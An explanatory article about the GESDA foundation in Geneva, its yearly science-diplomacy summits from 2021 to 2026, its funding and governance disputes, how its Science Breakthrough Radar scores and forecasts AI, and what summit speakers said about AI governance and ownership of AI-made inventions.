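# The GESDA Summit in Geneva and its work on AI governance, 2021 to 2026

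## What GESDA is and how its summit works

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a private, non-profit foundation in Geneva. It tries to tell diplomats which scientific breakthroughs to expect over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, while governments still have time to prepare. Its standing subjects include advanced artificial intelligence, quantum computing, neurotechnology and the engineering of climate and ecosystems. GESDA publishes its expectations in a yearly survey, the GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar. Since 2021 it has also held a meeting every October, formally called the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit, where scientists discuss those expectations with diplomats, officials, executives and donors.

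States do not negotiate at the summit. Ignazio Cassis, Switzerland's foreign minister and its president in 2022, told that year's participants that GESDA does not replace the legitimate actors of governance but is "a tool at their disposal", according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland's president touts value of anticipatory science diplomacy*.

### Founders, funders and leadership

GESDA's *How it all started* dates the idea for the foundation to 2018. The Swiss government and the canton of Geneva, working with the city, set it up in September 2019 for a three-year trial. Its statutes require GESDA to develop "an instrument of anticipation and action" and to give priority to international public-private partnerships. According to Swissinfo, the argument at the launch was that Geneva, which hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations, had to become the best place to discuss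 the issues of the coming decades if it was to withstand competition.

The foreign ministry paid CHF 3 million for the trial, and the canton and the city paid CHF 300,000 each. By the end of 2021 private donors had given more than all three combined, CHF 6.4 million, according to GESDA's *Rapport d'activités 2021* (2022). In March 2022 the federal government extended the mandate to 2032 and promised CHF 3 million a year from 2023, just under a third of the foundation's basic costs according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Science diplomacy* (2022). The public share was similar in 2024, when the accounts in GESDA's *Rapport d'activités 2024* (2025) show CHF 3.4 million of public money in a core income of CHF 10.7 million. Including income for specific projects, GESDA took in CHF 14.4 million, of which taxpayers supplied a little under a quarter and donors nearly all the rest. That year's summit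 cost CHF 1.4 million excluding staff, about a fifth more than budgeted.

GESDA's board, which had 13 members at the end of 2024, makes the decisions. The founders jointly appoint its chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, who used to run the food company Nestlé, and its vice-chairman, Patrick Aebischer, a neuroscientist and former president of the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL). Marilyne Andersen has managed the foundation as director general since 2025. Four forums advise the board but have no power to decide. GESDA's *Governance & Team* lists Michael Hengartner, president of the board of the federal institutes of technology, as chair of the academic forum, and Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, as chair of the diplomatic forum. Aebischer has chaired the impact forum, which is for companies, investors and philanthropists. Henrietta Fore, a former executive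 director of UNICEF who is now chief executive of a manufacturing and investment company, chairs the citizen forum.

The choice of Brabeck-Letmathe and Aebischer, who had sat on a Nestlé board, drew objections before the foundation started work. In March 2019 two Social Democrat members of parliament, Fabian Molina and Samira Marti, asked the government what GESDA was supposed to do and why people from Nestlé should lead it. The government answered that the two men had the experience and international standing to give the foundation global impact (Gsteiger, 2025, *Staatsgeld für eine Antizipator-Stiftung*). In June Molina moved to strike the CHF 3 million from the budget and lost by 137 votes to 51. By then Micheline Calmy-Rey, a former Swiss president from Molina's own party, had joined the project, which the newspaper NZZ thought had helped weaken the criticism.

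The objections persisted at the time of the third summit, in October 2023. In Swissinfo's *Technology governance*, Molina said that GESDA was probably not defending all of Nestlé's interests, but he doubted that managers who had spent their careers in multinationals would side with the world's most disadvantaged people. Roland Büchel, of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, argued that diplomacy belongs to governments and diplomats, so a foundation doing it with taxpayers' money could never have a clear role. Both men conceded that the sums were modest. Swissinfo, a media partner of the summit according to Expatica's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, also asked some twenty diplomatic missions whether anyone was travelling from their capitals to attend. Only the British and Japanese missions replied, and both said yes. The missing replies prove little, but they do not suggest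 that foreign ministries were eager to attend.

In reply, Jean-Marc Crevoisier, GESDA's communications director, asked himself whether the foundation was struggling to fit in with the prevailing debate and answered "maybe". He noted that it was young and that six foreign ministers were due to attend. Martin Müller, who directs the forecasting work, said that GESDA lacked the resources to take the Radar to every capital.

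None of this answers the charge of a conflict of interest, and neither did Aebischer's reply in 2019. According to Gsteiger's summary, he argued that the foundation was useful because politics needs help to react in time to fast-moving fields such as gene technology. His work in venture capital may be a likelier source of conflict than Nestlé. GESDA's *Who we are* lists him as a senior partner in a firm that invests in the life, physical and data sciences, which are much closer to the Radar's subjects than food is. As safeguards, GESDA has a compliance manual, which the board updated in October 2024, and an outside auditor, whose limited review does not test internal controls.

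### From forecast to action

Science diplomacy means using science in relations between states and using diplomacy to support or govern science. GESDA uses three categories that the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science set out in 2010. Research can inform foreign policy ("science in diplomacy"), diplomats can make international research possible ("diplomacy for science"), and states can use scientific ties to improve their relations ("science for diplomacy"). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is an example of diplomacy for science because governments created it by a convention some seventy years ago. That convention commits it to sharing its results. Leo Eigner, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that GESDA itself is science for diplomacy. Eigner thinks the foreign ministry uses it to pursue political aims beyond science,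 and that such initiatives are very hard to create quickly.

Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology before its effects are widespread. At the 2024 summit, GESDA reported, Tatiana Valovaya, director-general of the UN Office at Geneva, gave the example that people may soon live on the Moon, and said the world should have a treaty for that instead of relying on separate national laws. Cassis had argued two years earlier that diplomacy does not speed up once a problem is causing harm, so stakeholders should look for common ground beforehand and then hand the matter to states. The Swiss government quotes him as saying, "Once the challenge is there, the opportunity is gone." The argument's weakness is that rules made this early rest on forecasts, and a government that acts on a bad forecast puts its effort into the wrong problem. GESDA calls the combination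 of anticipatory governance and science diplomacy "anticipatory science diplomacy", and Gual Soler, in *A new report by GESDA*, wants anticipation to become a core skill of diplomats.

GESDA intends to move from forecast to action in a fixed order. Scientists around the world describe what they expect in their fields, and GESDA condenses their answers into the Radar. At the summit, it presents the results to diplomats, companies, philanthropists and the public. Where early joint action looks worthwhile, a working group of experts designs a response. GESDA then looks for partners to pay for it and for an international organisation, preferably one in Geneva, to host it. The first idea to complete this process was the Open Quantum Institute, which CERN hosts and the bank UBS funds. In 2021 GESDA named three stages, anticipation, acceleration and translation. By 2024 it had added a fourth, the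 integration of citizens.

The first cycle ran in a slightly different order. In March 2021, a committee of the board picked 16 topics for that year's summit, drawing on a meeting of scientists and diplomats the previous December, and marked eight of them as priorities. The first Radar came out in October, so the committee cannot have used the published survey to choose the topics. Eight working groups of scientists and diplomats then took up eight of the advances discussed at the summit.

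For 2024 GESDA budgeted CHF 13 million for its initiatives, which are separate from its core work, and spent 4.7 million. It had set aside 4.5 million for "new solutions" and expected 5 million in contributions towards them, but received and spent nothing under that heading. The Radar and the summit came out close to plan or above it. A foundation can repeat a survey and a conference every year on its own budget, but a response to a forecast is harder to fund because somebody else has to want it. Getting that support can also take years. GESDA had followed brain-computer interfaces since 2021, but it began to gather a coalition of foundations, hospitals and companies around them only at the 2025 summit.

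### Six summits

The first five summits each lasted three days. GESDA's *5th Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit concludes three days* announced another three-day summit for 2026, at the Palexpo convention centre. The later programme in GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit* covers two days, as does the news agency report in La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026).

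| Year | Dates | Venue | Theme or main topics | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7–9 October | Geneva | Sixteen emerging topics, set against the UN's development goals | 939 registered | GESDA |
| 2022 | 12–14 October | Geneva | AI in health, organoids (lab-grown miniature organs), geoengineering, cyber conflict | – | Expatica |
| 2023 | 11–13 October | CERN | AI, quantum computing, neurotechnology | About 1,200, in person and online | Swissinfo |
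| 2024 | 9–11 October | CERN | The Great Acceleration | – | GESDA |
| 2025 | 15–17 October | CERN | The Age of Possibility: Science, Sovereignty and Shared Futures | More than 1,000, in person and online | GESDA |
| 2026 | 14–15 October | Palexpo | People, machines, life, planet, society | Nearly 1,000 | La Télé |

The attendance figures do not show a trend because they measure different things. The 2021 figure is for registrations, while those for 2023 and 2025 combine in-person and online attendees. If the nearly 1,000 people reported in 2026 were all at Palexpo, that summit may well have had the largest in-person attendance of the six.

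### Sessions and who can attend

The 2025 summit had 90 speakers, more than 40 public sessions and every format that GESDA uses. In the plenaries, ministers, UN officials and senior scientists address the whole gathering, and GESDA releases the new Radar. In the panels, people from different fields discuss one question. In 2025, for instance, specialists in the oceans, outer space, cyberspace and Antarctica compared how states govern these shared domains and asked how openness can survive attacks on deep-sea internet cables.

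An anticipatory briefing is more structured. A scientist takes a topic from the Radar and describes where it is likely to be in 5, 10 and 25 years. This gives diplomats dates to debate, unlike a general talk on a field's promise. There were ten such briefings in 2025, according to GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report*. In one, Nici Wenderoth of ETH Zurich expected digital tools to transform sleep research within five years. In ten years, researchers could be assessing sleep treatments tailored to the individual, and in 25 they might engineer sleep precisely enough to prolong healthy life. The briefing also covered the risk of advertisers exploiting the same techniques.

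In two role-plays set in 2035 and 2045, which GESDA calls Anticipation Labs, participants had to work out how to govern a breakthrough in quantum technology or a cyber crisis involving brain implants. Ten workshops met behind closed doors to turn discussion into concrete recommendations, on subjects that included access to quantum technologies and the use of emerging technologies as weapons. These workshops are the part of the summit closest to the working-group stage of GESDA's method, but they are also the hardest part for outsiders to assess because they are private.

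The public sessions have been easy to follow remotely. GESDA livestreamed all of them in 2025, and Digital Watch's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator* describes all summit sessions as accessible online. The online audience was small. The 42 videos that GESDA put on YouTube from the 2025 summit had drawn 5,994 views and about 464 hours of watching when it compiled its figures, or about 140 views per video and under five minutes per view. GESDA also brought in 20 young people that year, who attended sessions and took part in workshops.

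The 2026 summit was by invitation only, according to the announcement on *GESDA*, a web page of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who was due to speak there. That fits poorly with the stage of GESDA's method meant to integrate citizens. The programme marked one event, GESDA Late, as open for registration. It was scheduled for the second evening, from 6 to 8:30 p.m.

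## How the Science Breakthrough Radar forecasts AI, and how the forecasts have held up

The dates that scientists present at the summit come from the Radar, so the summit's value to diplomats depends a good deal on how GESDA produces them. GESDA collects written forecasts from small groups of specialists and uses a wider survey of researchers to score each topic. It has changed the scoring method more than once since 2021.

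### From topic to forecast

For the first edition, GESDA assembled 68 experts in 2020 and drew up a long list of topics from nine workshops and more than 20 interviews, according to the method statement in GESDA (2022). Between February and May 2021, 104 scientists met in 25 further workshops. They narrowed each topic, divided it into four research areas and discussed what might happen in each after 5, 10 and 25 years. GESDA admits that a small part of its academic community chose the topics, and that the list leans towards their research interests and worldviews.

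New topics often begin as essays. GESDA invites a researcher to write about a trend the Radar does not cover, and forms an "Anticipation Committee" to pursue the subject if it looks promising. The fifth edition, published in October 2025 and labelled "2026", drew on more than 30 committees. GESDA reports that thirteen of them were new, and their subjects included advanced AI and mathematics.

A committee's workshop takes place online and lasts two to four hours. Participants receive three questions in advance: what breakthroughs may lie ahead, what obstacles stand in the way, and when researchers might overcome them. One discussant introduces each of the four research areas, and then everyone joins the discussion. GESDA publishes the participants' names but does not attribute remarks to them. Its writers turn the discussion into a brief, the participants edit it, and the chair approves it.

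GESDA does not ask the group to agree on the most likely future, and its writers are supposed to keep differing views in the text. This is a reasonable way to collect possibilities, but it means that a dated forecast in the Radar is a staff summary of a short conversation, and readers cannot tell whether the whole committee or only one member believed it.

GESDA revised the briefs for each yearly edition, but no sixth edition seems to have appeared in October 2026. By November, GESDA had regrouped its topics under five themes and was publishing each brief as the chairs approved it. AI now comes under the theme "Designing Machine Realities", and GESDA's *Science Anticipation* lists AI for science separately.

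### The anticipation potential score

A topic's score, called its anticipation potential, determines how far it sits from the centre of the Radar's circular chart. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, the score had three components: how uncertain the breakthroughs of the next 25 years are, how much they would transform science and society, and how much scope states have to act together now. Neither edition's introduction gives their weights, and GESDA (2024) refers readers to the online platform for details.

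The arithmetic is clearer for the versions before and after.

| Version | What researchers rate | How GESDA combines the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Time to maturity; transformational effect; awareness of the topic; impact on people, society and planet | A quarter each |
| 2024 and 2025 | Uncertainty; transformative effect; scope for multilateral action | No weights in the introductions |
| November 2026 | Impact on research; impact on people, societies and planet; time until major advances; openness of the research | A quarter each |

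In 2022 GESDA described its weighting as 75% to 25%, which makes the fourth component look minor. But the 75% was itself an average of three ratings. If T stands for timing, X for transformational effect, A for awareness and E for the impact on people, society and planet, the score was

0.75 × (T + X + A)/3 + 0.25 × E = (T + X + A + E)/4.

GESDA inverted two of the ratings, so that nearer breakthroughs and less-known topics scored higher. The 2026 version reverses the timing component, so topics now score higher if their major advances are further off. GESDA says the metric measures scope for action rather than urgency, because people can still shape a technology that is decades away.

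The effect is large for a field like AI. A hypothetical topic with breakthroughs due very soon would score 9 out of 10 for timing under the 2022 rule and 1 under the 2026 rule. If every other component stayed the same, its total would fall by two points out of ten. GESDA says the metric gives a comparable reading from year to year, but that can be true only for years scored under the same version.

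GESDA's current brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, explains the AI score. Researchers regard generative AI, which produces text and images, as transformative but also mature, with fairly clear effects, and this limits its score. The second research area covers robots and other "embodied" AI, along with world models, the internal representations that let a system predict what its actions will do. Significant advances there are close to ten years away and highly uncertain, which raises the score. The third area, AI for science, has the strongest need for multilateral cooperation. The fourth, the foundations of AI, is likely to keep developing and to influence other fields. GESDA averages the four areas into one score for AI, so generative AI, the technology people already use most, lowers the overall score. The chart therefore doesn't rank fields by how much they matter.

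The score also rests on a small survey. In 2022 GESDA contacted 8,680 researchers and heard from 743 in 70 countries. It reports a response rate of about 6.3%, but those figures give 8.6%. The survey covered 28 topics that year, so each drew about 27 replies on average if each person answered on one. GESDA acknowledges that most respondents were senior scientists in Europe and North America and that they do not represent their fields. Samples of that size are too small to support fine distinctions between scores. For example, the score for futures research rose from 0.519 in 2024 to 0.6073 in 2025, according to GESDA's *Futures Research*, but the rise may owe as much to who replied as to any change in the field.

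### AI in the Radar since 2021

GESDA was asking researchers about the future of machine learning before the first Radar came out. On a panel it organised in 2021, the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan named algorithms that include real-world abstractions and common sense as the field's holy grail for the next ten years, according to GESDA's *We, humans, have to be able to interpret what algorithms say*. Jordan also thought that "the formulating of new fundamental principles will need human scientists".

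The first Radar followed that October, 13 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Conversational AI already existed by then, which weakens the claim that the Radar anticipated it a year ahead. According to the investment firm Radical Ventures, Google published its research on Meena, a chatbot trained on public dialogue, in 2020 and followed it with LaMDA in 2021. LaMDA imitated conversation so well that one engineer claimed it was sentient. Few people foresaw how fast the public would take up such systems. Crediting GESDA with foresight would require a statement from 2021 that predicted mass use within a few years, not just a general expectation that machines would get better at conversation. Without the original wording and its time horizon, the claim is unproven.

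By 2023, GESDA's brief on AI described a field divided over scaling, or building ever larger models on ever more data. According to the brief, some researchers predicted that trustworthy and efficient AI would need new methods, while many others believed that further scaling could solve the outstanding problems well enough for many uses. GESDA's earlier text on language models, *Deeper machine learning*, called their performance in mathematics and logic "much less impressive" and noted that they could not keep learning after training.

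The fifth edition leans towards the sceptics of scaling. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* describes a "growing consensus" that significant improvement will require new approaches. It also calls it "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next", except that a smooth continuation is unlikely. The research areas have changed too. In 2023 they were deeper machine learning, AI that combines several types of data, AI on small devices, and alternatives to current methods. The current brief makes these forecasts:

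| Research area | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | New architectures learn from smaller, more varied datasets | Models combine different kinds of information; ethical alignment mechanisms reach practical use | Systems show adaptive creativity |
| World models and embodied AI | Rudimentary world models work in simulations | AI plans better in open-ended tasks; robots keep learning from experience | Robots match human manipulation and exploration and have advanced self-awareness |
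| AI for science | Discovery speeds up in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics | Researchers routinely use AI to form hypotheses and run digital experiments | AI generates and tests theories by itself |
| AI foundations | Models reason about causes; developers build in early safety constraints | New representations replace models based on correlation | Alignment with human values and democratic ideals is standard |

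The brief's discussion of risk is short. GESDA calls safety and alignment, meaning the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human values, "paramount" for public trust. Its most specific warning is that developers should not train systems with rewards for pure survival, so that AI remains a tool. It also reports a disagreement over whether a system's abstract reasoning should always be reducible to words or symbols that people can inspect. The brief contains no forecasts of AI deceiving its developers, escaping their control or helping someone build a weapon. The workshops' design may partly explain these omissions, since GESDA describes the workshops as "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused".

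The dates for alignment are also odd. The brief says safety should be foundational to any further adoption of generative AI, yet it forecasts that alignment mechanisms will reach practical use only at the ten-year horizon. Companies already use some of these mechanisms. OpenAI, for example, trained ChatGPT on human feedback before releasing it. So the forecast has either already come true or refers to much stronger mechanisms, which the brief does not define.

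### Kim's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Forecasts can be tested more clearly in mathematics than in most of the Radar's subjects, because a proof is either correct or not. At the October 2025 summit, Minhyong Kim, who directs the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences in Edinburgh, predicted that within five years AI would consistently outperform humans on problems that do not require entirely new theoretical frameworks. He expected it to generate interesting conjectures within ten years. Within 25 years, he expected the greatest contribution to come from defining the formal limits of AI in mathematics. Heilprin (2025) paraphrases these forecasts for GESDA in *Global Summit Focuses on Funding, Diplomacy, and Governance to Control Frontier Technologies*.

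Kim also chaired the committee behind the Radar's mathematics brief, which is far more cautious. GESDA's *Mathematics* predicts that in ten years, AI given small lemmas, or intermediate results, will be able to formally prove "modular parts" of large proofs. In 25 years, most mathematicians will use it as a digital assistant for routine tasks. The gap between the two forecasts is striking because GESDA created the entry for the topic only two months before the summit. The brief may be more cautious because it combines several people's views, not just its chair's.

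The brief soon became outdated. Early in 2026, publicly available models were producing valid proofs of minor but useful theorems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described mathematicians doing in a day what once took weeks or months, but found no single world-beating breakthrough. A month later, Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics*, reported "glimpses of original 'thought'" in some proofs, where models had made surprising connections between subfields. By August, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse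 them*.

Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of seven problems for which the Clay Institute offered a million dollars each. According to the Radar's earlier brief, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

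The proof was one of many recent successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results exceeded the brief's ten-year forecast in little more than a year. AI now contributes far more than modular parts of proofs, and does so on problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve. Kim's own forecast was much more accurate. Its direction was right, though its five-year horizon may turn out to be too long.

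Whether AI already meets Kim's five-year condition depends on two of its terms, one of which is "consistently". A count of solved problems does not show how often the same systems failed, or how people would have done on the same problems with the same effort. The Riemann proof was also a joint effort. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

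The other is "entirely new theoretical frameworks". If Alpöge and Claude had to invent one, they went beyond what Kim expected by 2030. If existing theory was enough, the proof is a very hard example of what Kim did expect. Lean can check that each step follows from the last, but not how new the ideas are, so mathematicians would have to study the proof to decide that.

The ten-year forecast is about posing problems, so a list of solved problems is little evidence of whether it will hold up. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, distinguishes between the two skills in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Williams thinks it is a misconception that mathematicians simply pull a conjecture out of a box and try to prove it. Somebody has to decide what is worth conjecturing, and Kim forecast that AI would do that well by 2035. Checking the forecast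 will require someone to judge whether AI's conjectures are "genuinely interesting".

In the last forecast, for 2050, Kim expects a theory of what AI cannot do in mathematics to open new fields, as earlier proofs of impossibility did, such as those ruling out a perpetual motion machine or a perfect system of deduction. Nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence for or against this. Even in 2050 mathematicians may disagree about which contribution was the greatest, because they disagree about what mathematics is for. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics has always been human understanding and that theorems and proofs are by-products, which would mean that a machine could prove every open conjecture and still leave much of the work undone.

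### Can anyone score the Radar?

Kim's first forecast is more precise than anything in the AI brief, but it is still open to dispute. The AI brief gives no probabilities, and its forecasts use comparatives such as "deeper" and "richer" without a baseline. To be scored, a forecast needs a deadline, a test that outsiders can apply and a stated chance. Suppose a committee had given a 20% chance that AI would help to prove one of the remaining Clay problems by the end of 2030. One standard measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The committee would now have a score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, where zero is perfect, and could compare its record with those of other forecasters.

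GESDA would answer that it never set out to predict. Its *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* describes the trends as "not absolute predictions" that "may develop in unforeseen ways". Elsewhere GESDA warns of the temptation to treat an anticipated future as "factual". Leonelli and Williams, two scholars whom GESDA published alongside the fifth edition, go further. Their paper, *The future of research*, calls technological innovation in globalised markets "unplanned and therefore highly unpredictable", though it concludes from this that governments should prepare early with a wide range of experts.

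The disclaimer is reasonable, but GESDA does not keep to it. Its website advertises the Radar as an overview of "breakthrough predictions". GESDA's *A Letter from the Chairmen* describes the breakthroughs as "not distant possibilities" but "emerging realities", and says that nations that fail to understand them "will be left behind". A government asked to act on a forecast has good reason to ask how earlier ones turned out. The disclaimer also does not rule out giving probabilities, since a 20% chance is not an absolute prediction.

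At its 2025 summit, GESDA launched a review of the Radar led by Stephen Toope, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The nine other members include the president of the University of Tokyo, the chief technology officer of Sony and the social scientist Alondra Nelson. According to GESDA (2025), the committee was to examine the Radar's content, method, format and ties with researchers, and to hold its main meeting in February 2026. GESDA calls the panel independent, but one member, Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, is president of EPFL, one of the federal institutes under Michael Hengartner, whose academic forum supplies the Radar's content.

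GESDA does not appear to have published any recommendations from the review. The new themes, rolling publication and new score came after the February meeting, and some may stem from it. However, GESDA credits only the philosopher Edouard Machery, for help with the score. The revised method also adds "Sense-Making Labs", in which social scientists and humanities scholars interpret what a forecast could mean for society. The method includes no step for checking old forecasts against events.

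## What speakers have said about AI at the summits

AI has been a subject at every GESDA summit, but it has never had a theme to itself. In 2021 it shared one of four "frontier issues" with quantum technology, according to GESDA. GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2022 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2023) still calls the strand "Quantum Revolution & Advanced AI". By October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, GESDA had reversed the order, and its *Proceedings of the 2023 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2024) uses the heading "Advanced AI & Quantum Revolution".

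AI lost that place in 2024, when GESDA built the programme around the "augmentation" of data, humans, ecosystems, and knowledge and diplomacy. The highlight of the data strand, where AI would seem to belong, was a panel on quantum computing. AI appears in none of the session titles in GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2024 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, although speakers raised it in many sessions. Part of the reason may be that GESDA's scoring of topics favours uncertain fields over mature ones such as generative AI. AI shared the theme "Intelligent Futures" with quantum technology in 2025, and "Machines" with quantum technology and robotics in 2026.

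### Whether governments can keep up

At the opening of the 2022 summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned that policymakers "run the risk of being reduced to bystanders" as science and technology advance (Gill, 2022, *Remarks by the Envoy on Technology at the 2nd Annual GESDA Summit*). ChatGPT appeared seven weeks later. GESDA announced a session on "Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" for 2023. A year later Patricia Gruber, science and technology adviser to the US secretary of state, admitted that the speed of AI adoption had surprised the State Department.

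Gruber was speaking in the opening plenary of 2024, "Building Preparedness in the Age of Acceleration", where she concluded that "technology is always going to lead policy". She said foreign ministries should therefore employ people with scientific expertise and let them build trust with policymakers before a crisis forces the two groups to talk. Arnaud de la Tour, who runs Hello Tomorrow, an organisation that connects start-ups with investors and companies, had more faith in markets. He said entrepreneurs as a group anticipate the future well because investors pay only for the projects that make sense, even though a single entrepreneur foresees it no better than anyone else. He did not think anyone could control this process from above.

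Investors, however, choose what they expect to be profitable, and an AI product can make money while harming other people. De la Tour partly conceded this when he said that entrepreneurs need support to understand the ethical consequences of their work. Subra Suresh, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, described a problem that all forecasters face. He said that governments spent huge sums on satellite navigation and nobody foresaw that ordinary people would carry it in their pockets.

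Tatiana Valovaya of the UN Office at Geneva wanted international law to be written early. She argued that states will now find it hard to agree on rules for cloud seeding, which can shift rainfall from one country to another, because they have used it without rules since the 1970s. Her other example, the Moon, weakens her case. A treaty on exploiting the Moon has existed for decades, but by her account none of the major spacefaring nations has signed it, so early rules evidently achieve little if the states that matter don't join. On AI, she pointed to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted the month before. She called it the first universal agreement on governing AI, though it is a political commitment and not a treaty.

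Ayaka Suzuki, who directs strategic planning in the UN secretary-general's office, was less keen on new treaties. On the panel "Nourishing Science Culture" the next day, GESDA reports, she said that states often fail to carry out the treaties they already have. Her team had studied neurotechnology and human rights and concluded that existing treaties would be enough, perhaps with some clarifications. She considered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change a good model for science-based policy, despite its disappointing results, and noted that the Compact promises a similar scientific panel for AI. But she warned that no text negotiated by more than 190 countries will ever be based purely on science. The following morning, Enrico Letta of GESDA's board called for science to be the foundation of all decisions.

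On the same panel as Suzuki, Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich, said legislators used to write laws to stay in place and give people certainty. He thought they should now expect to revise laws as they learn, and should build institutions for "rapid social learning and experimentation". Companies and citizens would have less of the certainty they value, but that may be worth accepting for AI, because a law that legislators can easily amend does less damage when the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong.

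By 2025, speakers had turned to how to prepare for new technologies in practice. On the panel "Anticipatory Diplomacy for Innovation and Emerging Technologies", the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel and India's principal science adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, presented their countries' cooperation as a way to prepare for technologies as well as predict them. According to GESDA, another panel, "Governing the Future", suggested new scientific communities that cross borders and represent all regions. Neither idea resolves whether AI needs new law, the point on which Valovaya and Suzuki disagreed.

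### AI in research, and who owns the results

Michael Hengartner launched the 2024 Radar the day after the Nobel committee gave the physics prize to researchers in machine learning. He saw the award as clear evidence that AI helps scientists make discoveries much faster. That afternoon, a panel titled "Rethinking Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Rapid Scientific Progress" took up one consequence, the legal question of who owns an invention when a machine does part of the inventing.

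Anthony Taubman, a former director of intellectual property at the World Trade Organization, compared AI with photography. Some people in the 19th century denied that photographers were creators because they only pointed and operated a machine. Taubman also cited the Thaler case, in which Britain's highest court held that only a human can count as the inventor on a patent. He expected courts to find that principle harder to maintain if AI begins to outstrip human inventiveness. Ken Natsume, an assistant director general of the World Intellectual Property Organization, said countries already disagree about copyright in AI-made music and images. Some people see human creativity in the user's instructions, while others see none because nobody can explain how the system arrived at its product.

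Christine Allan de Lavenne, an intellectual property attorney, argued that nobody should own the output of an AI tool. She said the law has always protected what people create and not what they discover, which is why no one can own a law of nature. People should still be able to patent the AI tools they build and protect the work they do with a tool's output. She also wanted to revisit the usual 20-year life of a patent, since innovation has accelerated.

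James Donovan, head of science policy at OpenAI, did not think that AI was a special case. He said it is essential to some breakthroughs, but so are microscopes and particle accelerators. He also argued that AI reduces the risk of doing research by automating the process, and that the rewards should change accordingly. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a system that automates research raises the question of whether it is the inventor, which doesn't arise with a microscope because its user does the inventing. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, and Donovan asked for licensing agreements that would suit AI companies as well as the users of their technology.

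Taubman's best argument for settling the matter soon was what had happened with software. According to GESDA's summary, the industry pretended in the 1980s that a computer program was the same as a novel. Programs were therefore protected for the author's life plus 70 years, and the chance to design something more suitable was lost.

In 2025 Anna Koivuniemi, head of the Impact Accelerator at Google DeepMind, gave a fireside chat called "Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI". It centred on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Predicting these structures had been an open problem for decades, and the work won AlphaFold's creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Koivuniemi estimated that the same results would otherwise have taken "hundreds of years of research". In one example given by GESDA, a European group is using AlphaFold's structure for vitellogenin,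 a honeybee protein, in its work on disease-resistant bees.

Koivuniemi also considered whether AI could generate new scientific theories. AlphaFold is weak evidence that it could, because it predicts the shape a protein will take, whereas a theory would have to explain why proteins fold as they do and apply to cases outside the data. The Radar's current brief forecasts that AI will manage this by itself only in 25 years, though Kim expected it to produce interesting mathematical conjectures within ten.

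### Power between states

In 2024, Suresh said that US industry was spending more than three times as much as the federal government on basic research and development, whereas the two had spent the same amount ten or twelve years earlier. This shift affects any government hoping to steer AI, and governments outside the United States have even less influence over the American companies that do much of this work. As a remedy, Gruber pointed to a voluntary partnership that she said President Biden had just announced, in which nine large US AI companies would help spend $100 million on access to AI for developing countries.

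Other speakers wanted countries to have their own capabilities. Andrzej Szeptycki, an under-secretary of state at Poland's science ministry, said that governments need "sovereign control" over AI and need to know who is using it for political influence. Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, argued that wider capability would also make agreement easier, because countries that understand a technology share more of a common language and can negotiate standards and ethics together. He offered his country's space programme as a model. Of the 450 people who worked on its Mars mission, 200 were Emiratis and 150 came from American universities.

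That model depends on foreign universities being free to cooperate. Stephen Toope of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research warned on the science-culture panel that export controls and research security rules were multiplying and could limit what science achieves. Gasser agreed and urged university leaders to push back against national security policies that close channels of communication. Governments that seek sovereign control over AI are likely to want more such restrictions, so it is not easy to pursue both Szeptycki's aim and Sharaf's.

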